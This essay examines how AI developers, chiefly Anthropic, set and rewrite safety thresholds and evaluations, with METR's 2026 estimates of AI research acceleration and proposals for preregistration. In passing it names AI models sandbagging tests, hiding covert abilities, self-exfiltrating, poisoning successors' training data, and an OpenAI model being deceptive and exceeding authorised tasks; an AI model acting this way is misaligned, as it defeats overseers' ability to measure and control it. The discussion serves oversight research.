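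Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a Risk Report in August 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes through its argument claim by claim in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic divides the risk from misalignment (roughly, a model acting in ways a reasonable person would object to) into misbehaviour it knows about and misbehaviour it may have missed. For each kind, it multiplies the probability by the expected harm and by the share of that harm its safeguards would fail to prevent. Mowshowitz points out that this multiplication is true by definition. Anthropic makes its assumptions when it judges the size of each factor and when it claims to have considered enough ways for things to go wrong.

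### Seven open choices

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, describe how developers usually test a model that already exists:

1. Work out the ways in which the model could cause harm.
2. Design proxy tasks, which are tests that stand in for the harmful activity.
3. Try to get the model to do the proxy tasks.
4. If it can, take some action, such as holding back the release until the risk is under control.

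If the model can't do the proxy tasks, the developer infers that it probably has no dangerous abilities. To reach that conclusion, the developer has to make at least seven choices that the data do not settle.

| Choice | What the developer decides | A choice that favours reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Which kinds of harm to consider | Leave out a harm the model could do |
| Proxy tasks | Which tests stand in for the harm | Use tests that a dangerous model could fail |
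| Elicitation | How hard to try to bring out the model's abilities | Stop after a few crude prompts |
| Test setup | What software, tools and time the model gets | Use software that suits the model badly |
| Baseline | What to compare the result with | Compare with something already dangerous or fast |
| Threshold | What level calls for precautions | Set it just above the expected result |
| Combining evidence | What to conclude when results disagree | Act only if every result is alarming |

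Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want regulators to make developers publish their assumptions and justify each one to outside experts. They discuss assumptions about threat models, proxy tasks and elicitation, and others that developers need when predicting what future models will do. Developers usually watch for precursor abilities, such as basic programming, that should appear before a dangerous ability, such as writing code with a well-hidden back door. They therefore have to assume that the precursor will appear first, and early enough for someone to notice it and stop training. Barnett and Thiergart say that no method exists for predicting how large the gap between the two abilities will be, or even whether there will be one.

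Requiring a developer to declare an assumption doesn't stop it from choosing that assumption for its result, and it wouldn't have stopped the camera company either. Expert review would do more, provided the experts asked what results other assumptions would have produced. Barnett and Thiergart also want development to halt when a developer can't justify its assumptions, and they think nobody can yet justify many of them. They accept that their rule, applied strictly, would stop a good deal of AI development. Someone who thinks that goes too far can still use their list to find the choices a developer hasn't explained.

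### Harms and tests that a developer leaves out

When a developer leaves a danger out of its threat model, evidence about that danger no longer counts. Every report has to leave some dangers out, and a developer can usually give a respectable reason for its choices. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's August argument about misalignment covers models that do harm on purpose, and excludes careless code and honest mistakes. Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI's agents had recently broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that most of the harm there was incidental. Anthropic also left cyberattacks out of its core threat models, apparently because it didn't consider them catastrophic enough on their own.

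Anthropic listed eight ways a model could deliberately cause harm, such as copying itself out of the company's control or poisoning the training data of its successors. Mowshowitz argues that having an answer to each of the eight is little evidence that Anthropic could handle a ninth, because it prepared its answers with those eight in mind. The answers would be better evidence if Anthropic had put its safeguards in place first and somebody else had then picked the eight dangers.

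METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, raised a similar objection to Anthropic's previous Risk Report, from February 2026. METR thought the report's argument about automated research overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research. It also concluded that a survey of how staff used the models provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

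A proxy task can be a poor test even when the threat model is right. Under Barnett and Thiergart's condition, a model that fails the proxy task must also be unable to do the dangerous one. Suppose a developer tests whether a model can write a program from scratch to break into a hospital's computers. The model fails, but it could have carried out the attack by adapting a program that criminals already sell, so the test doesn't meet the condition.

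Experts who know how attackers work can help a developer look for such shortcuts when the risk is misuse by people. Barnett and Thiergart see no comparable way to justify a proxy task when the risk is a model acting on its own, because the model may find a route that no human would think of.

A test can also become too easy to be useful. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that by August, models scored so close to the top on Anthropic's clearest evaluations that the tests no longer registered improvements. A developer then has to rely more on surveys, expert opinion and other evidence that leaves more room for judgement.

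### Finding nothing by not looking hard

Scientists usually hope to find an effect, and p-hackers try many analyses until one shows it. A developer testing for dangerous abilities often hopes to find none, so it is biased towards a null result and can get one by trying only a few analyses.

Suppose a model can complete a dangerous task in 20% of attempts if the tester prompts it carefully, but in only 4% if the prompts are crude. The developer will report no dangerous ability if every attempt fails. Assuming that attempts are independent, the chance of that happening is:

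| | 5 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Careful prompts | 33% | 1% |
| Crude prompts | 82% | 44% |

A developer who makes five attempts with crude prompts will wrongly clear this model 82% of the time. Simmons and colleagues reached a false-positive rate of 60.7% by combining four researcher degrees of freedom. Using those took the researcher extra work, whereas weak elicitation saves the developer time and money. A developer may therefore have innocent reasons for weak elicitation, such as a deadline, and a record of every test it ran won't show the prompts that nobody tried.

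Even a developer that tries hard may scrutinise alarming results more closely than reassuring ones, as the students did with the fictitious enzyme test. Testers will probably look for a grading error or a leaked answer if a model unexpectedly succeeds, but they may not check for a crashed tool if the model fails.

A safety tester who tries 50 prompts should pay most attention to the one that works best, because a criminal needs only one that works. This reverses the usual advice to scientists, who shouldn't report only the most striking result after trying 50 versions of an analysis. Averaging all 50 prompts would hide the danger, much as the poor specifications hid the effect of inflammation on depression in Del Giudice and Gangestad's simulation. The best of 50 results will still be partly luck, so the tester should try the winning prompt again on new tasks before estimating how capable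 the model is.

The amount of elicitation needed depends on the threat. For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart suggest giving testers more access than the public will get, such as a version of the model without safety training and the ability to train it further. If these testers fail, the public, with less access, will probably fail too. For a model acting on its own, testers would have to elicit nearly everything the model can do. But they may not know the best methods, and the model might deliberately underperform.

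Developers want high scores on other tests, because good results attract customers. Suppose a model scores 100% on a reasoning test when its developer adapts the software to the model, but only 70% on the test's standard setup. The developer will advertise the 100%.

If the same gap appeared on a test of dangerous abilities, the developer would prefer to report the 70%. If a safety framework called for precautions at 80%, a developer could put the same model on either side of the threshold without making a false statement. The standard setup is better for comparing models. To find out what a determined user could get a model to do, the tester should use the most effective setup that user could build.

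### Comparing and adding up

After testing a model, a developer must still decide what to compare the results with. It can estimate the total risk the model creates, or only the risk it adds in a world where rivals already offer similar models. The second estimate will usually be lower, and it falls further each time a rival releases a dangerous model. Anthropic's August report gives both, so readers can see how much the choice changes the estimate.

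The developer also writes the threshold and can rewrite it later. The Next Web reports that Anthropic rewrote two of its thresholds before the August report.

Finally, somebody has to combine the evidence. Three reasons to think a model is safe are worth much less if they all depend on one assumption, such as the model being unable to hide its intentions, because they can all fail at once. A list of the reasons may not show that they share an assumption.

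Anthropic's misalignment argument starts with the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. The company acknowledges that several later claims would fail if this one were false. Taken at face value, its claims implied a "very low" risk, but Anthropic rated the risk as "low", one level higher, to allow for its uncertainty.

### Did Anthropic's progress double?

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns how fast AI is speeding up AI research. If models help to build their successors, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version in force from July 2026. Anthropic meets the threshold when both of these hold:

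- It observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
- The increase is plausibly due to AI doing research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". SiliconANGLE reported that the company was less confident than before that it remained below that threshold. In a private version of the report, which METR read, Anthropic wrote that its central estimate was just below two and more likely too high than too low, but that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

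"Not yet by a factor of 2" is correct for 1.97, but it would also be correct for 1.2, so the public couldn't tell how close the company was to 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

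A rough calculation supports METR's view. If Anthropic's estimate of 1.97 was about as uncertain as METR's own later estimate, and as likely to be too high as too low, there was about a 46% chance that the true figure was above 2. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which would lower that chance somewhat.

METR published its own estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

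The interval accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choices METR had to make, some of which changed the estimate a lot.

| Analysis | Later rate divided by earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 |
| Without the latest unreleased models | About 1.7 |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 |
| With a one-off jump as well as a faster trend | 1.63 |
| With other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |

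A developer can choose a baseline period that favours it. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic's threshold refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, which may have come in a different period. According to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), recent scores on METR's graph rise by about 29 points a year. A ratio of 1.9 therefore implies an earlier rate of about 15 points a year. If Anthropic had sustained 20 points a year in some earlier period, recent progress would be only 1.45 times as fast.

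The earlier period may have been slow. nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that OpenAI's models began improving roughly twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Anthropic may have been getting the same benefit a year later, in which case the 2024–2025 baseline makes an ordinary catch-up look like an acceleration. METR itself warned that a slow historical rate could have inflated its estimate, as EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports.

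METR's estimate of 1.4, which included models from all developers, does not necessarily confirm this suspicion. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two explanations for the gap, which have different implications. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make 1.9 an overestimate, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

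Like an IQ score, an AECI score measures performance on a set of tests. Anthropic chooses the tests and has changed them. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, by abstatisticalconsulting, notes that Anthropic used 11 evaluations to estimate Claude Opus 4.8's score at launch, compared with 25 for earlier launches. The scores of older models on the new graph had also shifted slightly.

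Different measures can suggest different amounts of progress for the same model. The August report describes an unreleased system called Model 2. Mowshowitz notes that it was only 1.5 points ahead on AECI, or about a month of progress. On a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. The second test might reasonably count for more in a threshold about automated research, though a change in one model's score can't show whether the pace of progress has doubled.

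AECI also covers only well-specified tasks with checkable answers. Progress on these may be faster than on open-ended research, and training aimed at benchmarks would widen the gap.

A developer can choose which models to include in an estimate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding Anthropic's latest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Those models kept improving faster than the old trend. This weakened another explanation, consistent with the public models alone, that Claude Mythos was a single large jump after which progress returned to its old pace. But dprkay found that a jump followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the old one fitted the data quite well. The developer can also choose whether to count the jump as faster progress or as a one-off.

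**Task difficulty.** The widest range, 1.1 to 2.9, comes from different assumptions about how difficulty is spread across the benchmark tasks. Suppose one model solves 80 of 100 tasks and its successor solves 90. The harder the extra ten are compared with the first 80, the more the successor has improved. Newer models improve mostly on the hardest tasks, so recent progress looks faster under an assumption that stretches the top of the difficulty scale and slower under one that compresses it. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives METR tried fitted the data about equally well, so the data are little help in choosing between them.

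The same problem affects METR's best-known measure, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a human takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's method assumed that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, relaxed that assumption using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Anyone who treated the two jumps as equal would misjudge when progress was fast.

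Modelling errors can also go unnoticed in such methods. METR (2026) described a mistake in its own calculations that had made progress look faster than it was. Correcting it cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. METR has no stake in Anthropic's threshold, so neutral analysts can make such errors too.

Every row of the table can be reasonably defended, as could every baseline for the speed cameras, so a company that wanted to stay below its threshold could choose 1.4 and a critic could choose 2.9. METR published the range, which makes its work a small multiverse analysis. It judged overall that progress had roughly doubled, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. That judgement rested partly on evidence that Anthropic did not allow it to publish.

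### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

The threshold's second condition requires separate assumptions. METR thought that factors other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026. From that guess, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast.

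The rule can be read in two ways. If it requires overall progress to double, with AI as a plausible cause, a total speedup of 2 that is mostly due to AI would qualify. If it requires AI's contribution alone to double the pace, a contribution of 1.7 is too small. Cotra uses the first reading and concludes that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

A developer can also measure how much faster its staff work and calculate the effect on overall progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers were producing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that if the code was as good as before, the figure still implied that researchers were more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagreed. In informal polls that October, Anthropic's staff estimated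 their own speed-up at about 12 times on average, but they voted with emoji reactions, and METR gave the result little weight.

Even a perfect measure of staff productivity wouldn't settle the matter, because researchers are only one input to progress. Cotra works out roughly how much faster they would have to be:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. If each contributed half in the past, and only the algorithms sped up, they would have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra allows for anything from two to three times.
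2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, the labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the new pace, the speed-up needed might be about ten times.

Anthropic once used a very different figure. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes the company as saying that a doubling would need a gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. Staff reported a fourfold gain, so that means about 40 times. The Redwood post estimates about 5 times, and cites a model from the AI Futures Project, Lifland's group, that implies about 8. They may partly disagree about what "productivity" means, since a researcher who produces four times as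 much code hasn't necessarily done four times as much research.

The same fourfold gain therefore leaves the company either far below its threshold or close to it, depending on a conversion rate that nobody has measured. With a 12-fold gain, Anthropic would be past a doubling according to the answers of Redwood, the AI Futures Project and Cotra, but less than a third of the way to the required gain according to its own earlier figure.

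With so much uncertainty, the outcome depends on what the developer does by default. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 neither establishes that progress has doubled nor rules it out. On that evidence, the developer can carry on if its framework calls for precautions only once someone has shown a doubling, but has to take precautions if the framework calls for them until someone has ruled one out. In August, Anthropic told the public that it hadn't reached a doubling and wrote privately that it plausibly had, so it was in effect using the first rule.

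## Can developers bind themselves with thresholds set in advance?

A developer can settle that default before it has any results by writing it into its safety framework. A framework consists largely of if-then commitments, in which the developer commits to certain precautions if a model reaches a certain level of ability. The threshold is then an assumption fixed in advance, as the baseline would have been if the camera company had named it in 2023.

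### What an if-then rule fixes

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. An earlier edition allowed Anthropic to deploy a model if it was far enough below the thresholds, or if it had passed one and the stronger safeguards were already in place.

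The table compares a pre-analysis plan with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

| | Pre-analysis plan | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|
| What it fixes | Hypotheses, exclusions and statistical tests | Thresholds, planned precautions and how Anthropic reports on risk |
| How precisely | Often down to the individual regression | Mostly in words, without naming the tests that will decide |
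| Who applies it | The researchers | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy |
| Who may amend it | The researchers, who should disclose the change | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps govern the company |
| Who checks | Usually nobody, except for a registered report | An outside firm reviews procedure about once a year, and outside experts review some risk reports |

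Anthropic can change a threshold without advance notice, because it only has to publish an amendment by the day it takes effect. The yearly review covers whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

A developer also has more to lose from a framework than researchers have from a plan, since it may have to delay a product rather than report a null result. The developer can also usually predict the result. Suppose the camera company had promised a refund if more than 110 people were injured in 2025. By October the count is 104, and the company proposes raising the limit to account for growth in traffic. The change may be sensible, but the council would want to know whether the company would have proposed it if the count had been 60.

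### From fixed tests to arguments

Anthropic's first policy required the company to test its models every three months, spend 1% of computing power on elicitation, and leave a sixfold margin, so that a model that passed would still be below the threshold after being scaled up sixfold. In October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months and replaced the other two figures with general requirements, such as matching the effort it would expect from a real attacker. It also stopped relying on tests specified beforehand, because they might miss new risks or give warnings too early.

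The company had also found the original rules hard to follow. Anthropic reported that during the first year it finished one round of tests three days late, changed the tasks in another test, and in one domain hadn't designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin. Some tests also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged that all these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that its policy needed more flexibility. More flexibility is a better response to the three-day delay than to the weak elicitation, which can lead a company to clear a dangerous model.

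How much precision Anthropic gave up is debatable. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* objected that the decision now lay with a chief executive who had every incentive to deploy. Another replied that the old policy hadn't fully specified any test either.

At least one of the original thresholds seems to have been wrong. It concerned a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own, and crossing it would have triggered stronger safeguards. In 2024 Anthropic decided that the level it first chose didn't justify those safeguards, and made the threshold a "checkpoint" that would only prompt more testing.

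However, the 2024 policy required Anthropic to make the case that a model was far enough below each threshold, so doubt counted against the model. This mattered in early 2026, when one threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached that threshold, but that crossing it was becoming harder to rule out, and the judgement more subjective. Instead of relying on that judgement alone, the company published a report on the model's sabotage risk, much like the one the policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

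Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and dropped the entry-level threshold. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated what the company planned to do itself from what it recommended for the whole industry. The stricter measures, such as security against the best-resourced attackers, became recommendations, which the company said it could not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace.

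The default also changed, so that a model now reaches the threshold for automated research when Anthropic determines that it has. Doubt no longer counts against the model in the same way. Anthropic must still discuss in its risk reports whether a model has crossed a threshold, but a reader who disagrees with its conclusion can't point to a rule the company has broken.

### Three wordings in five months

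Anthropic wrote the new research threshold in February and reworded it in April and July. The February version referred to a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic chose the pace of progress in version 3.1 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. It also added that a model could meet the threshold by being able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

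The comparison also changed. Suppose progress on an ability index is now 20 points a year. It averaged 12 points a year from 2018 to 2024, and its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much was 15. Without AI's help, it would have slowed to 9, because the easy gains have already been made.

| Wording from | Anthropic compares the current pace with | Ratio | Has progress doubled? |
|---|---|---|---|
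| 24 February | The pace of 2018 to 2024 | 1.7 | No |
| 2 April | The pace it would expect without AI's help | 2.2 | Yes |
| 8 July | Both that pace and the fastest earlier sustained pace | 2.2 and 1.3 | No |

So whether the same facts meet the threshold can depend on which month's version is applied. Anthropic said it made the July change because it wanted the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, which may never happen if AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere. For the same purpose, in July it also replaced the requirement, in place since April, that a continuing trend "could lead" to still faster progress with a requirement that this seem likely.

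These reasons are plausible, and none depends on how close Anthropic was to the threshold. But both July changes made the threshold harder to meet, and the company made them after seeing much of the evidence. Its models had been improving faster since late 2025. METR later judged that Anthropic had plausibly crossed even the July version by 15 July, a week after it took effect, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. Gelman and Loken's problem applies here too. Anthropic may have chosen the wording without regard to the results, but readers can't know what it would have written if progress had been slow.

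The May change to the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons was less one-sided. Until then, a model met the threshold if it gave significant help to, for example, a moderately resourced team backed by experts, with a weapon capable of damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Under the new wording, the model must substitute for one of the few hundred specialists in the world whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to recruit, but damage comparable to that of COVID-19 is enough.

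A model that replaces such a specialist for a weapon on the scale of COVID-19 therefore meets only the new threshold, while a model that greatly helps a team build something far worse, without replacing the specialist, meets only the old one. Whether the change made the policy stricter depends on which kind of model arrives first, and Anthropic said only that the new wording tracked the danger better. In October, the company's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, still used the old wording.

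### A public log of changed goals

Anthropic has a better system for recording changes to its roadmap than to the policy's thresholds. It calls the roadmap's goals public targets rather than hard commitments, but it dates and explains every change and keeps the earlier text. It logged 12 changes between April and October 2026.

In one clear success, the company met its goal of finding ways round its biological-weapons filters as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its bounty programme could. It tested its automated system on eight questions against three generations of filter, and the system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 combinations.

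Other entries look more like departures from a plan. Ten days before a security study was due, Anthropic moved the deadline from 15 May to 30 September and said it was reassigning the staff to more urgent security work. The wider project was supposed to include physical security controls. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of the old texts, lists the project as completed, although according to the log the company had concentrated on other parts.

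Anthropic's goal of upholding Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how its models should behave, was due on 1 October. The company retired the goal on 19 October. It had done much of what it promised, but had tested its own safety arguments less thoroughly than intended. It had also stopped routinely checking its training data against the constitution, because the checks found nothing that other reviews had missed.

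Goldacre's team needed between one and seven hours to compare one drug trial with its registration. Anyone can check one of Anthropic's goals in a few minutes, because the company puts the old target beside its account of what it did. The company still judges its own performance, and readers can't verify that the training-data checks found nothing. But they can see in the log that it retired a goal, which nobody outside the company would otherwise have noticed.

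### A threshold met by expectation

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic described the research threshold in the prospectus for its planned public share sale. Zinner (2026) compared successive drafts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article written with the help of a bot. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it admitted in an amended prospectus that this had already happened, and added that it might "imminently meet" the threshold.

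On 10 November Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed in current models. The day before, it had published a safety document saying that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. The statements are compatible because the safety document's assessment concerns a single model, while the later statement concerns the direction of the company's research.

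A rule written in advance did play a part here. Since April, Anthropic's rule had counted expected doublings as well as observed ones, and the company applied that clause seven months later, when the answer was unwelcome. The clause is also sensible, because benchmarks measure finished models, and by the time they show a doubling, the research behind it is months old.

But a threshold based on expectation gives the developer more room for judgement, because the developer also chooses the forecast. Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much faster it expected progress to be, or when. Zinner notes that the company had stopped METR from publishing some material, including forecasts for future models. Readers therefore know that Anthropic thinks it has crossed the threshold, but can't check whether the same forecast would have led to the same answer in August.

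Meeting the threshold also obliged Anthropic to do little. Its plans at that level include ambitious security research, comprehensive records of its AI development, and systematic checks on how its models behave. None of them requires it to stop training or releasing models. Anthropic said it was "evaluating the implications", and as of 12 November Zinner could find no announcement outside the prospectus.

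Anthropic's policy requires a full external review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the research threshold. This requirement should have applied automatically. But in November the company said it had met the threshold without saying that any existing model had crossed it, and the policy doesn't make clear whether a review is required in that case.

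Anthropic may have been candid about meeting its threshold partly because the consequences were light. Frankel found that Europe's strict deficit limit, by contrast, encouraged governments to make optimistic forecasts. If crossing the threshold had meant an immediate halt, Anthropic would have had a much stronger reason to keep finding that progress was just below double.

### Two releases held back

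Developers have also held models back when no published threshold clearly required it. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

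Jain's explanation suggests that OpenAI applied a standard rather than simply acting on unease. It leaves out what result the standard required and whether OpenAI had set it before seeing how the model behaved. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said that stricter requirements were slowing its releases, so its standards were apparently changing during this period. The decision was costly and cautious, so OpenAI probably hadn't bent the standard in its own favour. But outsiders can't use this decision to predict what OpenAI will do with the next model that falls short.

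Anthropic's decision was more clearly a fresh judgement. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In the essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes the company's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral, and hopes to formalise them over time.

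The policy allowed this pause but did not require it. Since April it had stated that Anthropic was free to pause in any circumstances. Two of its rules can force a delay, both for highly capable models. If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and it is clear that no competitor will have one soon, Anthropic must delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. If all the competitors with such models can already make that argument, Anthropic must delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Amodei described the steps as voluntary, which suggests that neither rule forced this pause.

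An earlier decision looks similar. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic didn't plan to release its strongest internal model, though it wasn't slowing development broadly. Anthropic was saying publicly at the time that it hadn't reached the research threshold.

The two clearest acts of restraint that autumn owed little to published thresholds, and the one threshold that a developer said it had met led to no immediate restraint. A company that is more careful than its rules require can later become less careful without breaking them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the company's October filing as saying that it would not slow down unless the whole industry did, but a month later it paused releases on its own. An outsider who relied on either statement would have had trouble predicting the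 company's next one.

### Should a developer keep to a threshold it now thinks is wrong?

Critics such as Mowshowitz want developers to honour their thresholds even if those thresholds later seem wrong. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz concluded that the February rewrite of Anthropic's policy left almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models. Anthropic promised to make a good argument for safety but kept the right to decide what counted as a good one.

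The argument for keeping even a bad threshold is that a developer has little reason to re-examine it until a model approaches it, and by then the developer wants to find something wrong. Suppose a developer has ten thresholds, two of them badly set. As each threshold begins to cost it money, the developer spots both bad ones but also persuades itself that four of the eight sound ones are faulty. It will amend six thresholds, four of which were sound. It may have a respectable reason for each amendment, as the camera company had for its baseline.

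Developers reply that they wrote the early rules when they knew much less. The threshold for self-copying models supports this, since following it would have meant strengthening safeguards against a danger that Anthropic no longer thought serious at that level. Unnecessary safety work takes staff away from work that is needed. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, also judged in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow in practice. But it feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

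Amodei puts more weight on transparency and outside scrutiny. He argues in the essay that publishing detailed analyses of risk improves public oversight, and that developers should admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who have much the same access as employees. Anthropic has begun working with some. The record since February partly supports his view. Mowshowitz doubted that the new risk reports would be worth much, but later admitted being wrong because Anthropic had disclosed alarming things it could have kept quiet. METR also told the public in its review that the company was much closer to doubling than the company's own report had implied.

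Even so, disclosure depends on the developer's consent. METR could share its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Transparency can also replace a detailed rule about testing more easily than it can replace a promise about what happens next, because a reader who learns that a developer is near its threshold still needs to know what the developer will do.

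### Changing a threshold without escaping it

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Mowshowitz's complaint is mainly about a developer that escapes a threshold as it approaches, and Anthropic's is about being stuck with a bad one for good. An amendment procedure could address both:

1. The developer publishes any change that loosens a threshold, with its reasons, 90 days before the change takes effect. A change that only adds precautions can take effect at once.
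2. The old wording continues to govern every model that the developer had already tested when it proposed the change.
3. Until the old wording has lapsed for all of its models, the developer reports its verdict under both versions.
4. A body that doesn't answer to the chief executive decides whether a change is a loosening, and has to approve it if so.
5. The same steps apply to changes in the procedure.

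Under this procedure, Anthropic could still have reworded its research threshold in July, but the April wording would have remained in force until October. In August, Anthropic would have had to report whether progress had doubled relative to the pace expected without AI's help, and whether it had doubled relative to the fastest earlier pace. Readers could then have seen whether the rewording changed the verdict, as they saw that the verdict on the tax bill depended on which of CBO's two published estimates was used.

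Developers would have to follow a bad rule for a while. Anthropic, for example, would have had to treat some models as dangerous under the old self-copying threshold after it had stopped believing in that threshold. This would last only until the next model, which would fall under the new rule. The greater difficulty is that a rival could get ahead in the meantime. The independent body could be allowed to waive the delay in an emergency, provided that it published its reasons and the developer still reported both verdicts.

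Anthropic's trust is the obvious candidate for that body. Since April 2026 it has been able to demand an external review of a risk report, and it approves the choice of reviewers. But the board only has to consult the trust on changes to the policy, and Mowshowitz reads the October filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule it. A trust that the company can overrule would make a quiet amendment more embarrassing but could not prevent it.

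The procedure also covers only a threshold's wording. Anthropic's policy doesn't name the tests used to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, so the company could still change the benchmark, the baseline period or the amount of elicitation. To prevent that, it would have to commit to the evaluation in advance.

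## Can an AI safety evaluation be preregistered?

A developer can preregister a safety evaluation much as a psychologist preregisters an experiment, by filing its tests, methods and pass mark before seeing any results. The timing is harder to get right because a developer can usually test a model long before anyone outside the company knows it exists.

### What the proposals would fix

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, is the most detailed proposal. It divides an evaluation into six phases. In the first three, evaluators write down the evaluation's purpose, the methods they have chosen and why, how they will analyse the data, and what would count as success. They file this plan in a time-stamped repository, publicly or privately, before collecting the main data. At the end, they file a report that explains every departure from the plan.

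Carro and colleagues are partly responding to system cards, the reports that developers publish alongside new models. The recent cards they examined gave very little information about why the developer had chosen its tests, or whether it had run others and left them out. If developers registered their lists of tests, readers could spot any missing from the card.

Carro and colleagues think the protocol is most useful when the results will serve as evidence, as in an audit. They consider it a poor fit for very short timelines, pure exploration and routine tests with settled methods. But developers are often in a hurry to release a model, so they could claim the short-timeline exception for most of their safety evaluations.

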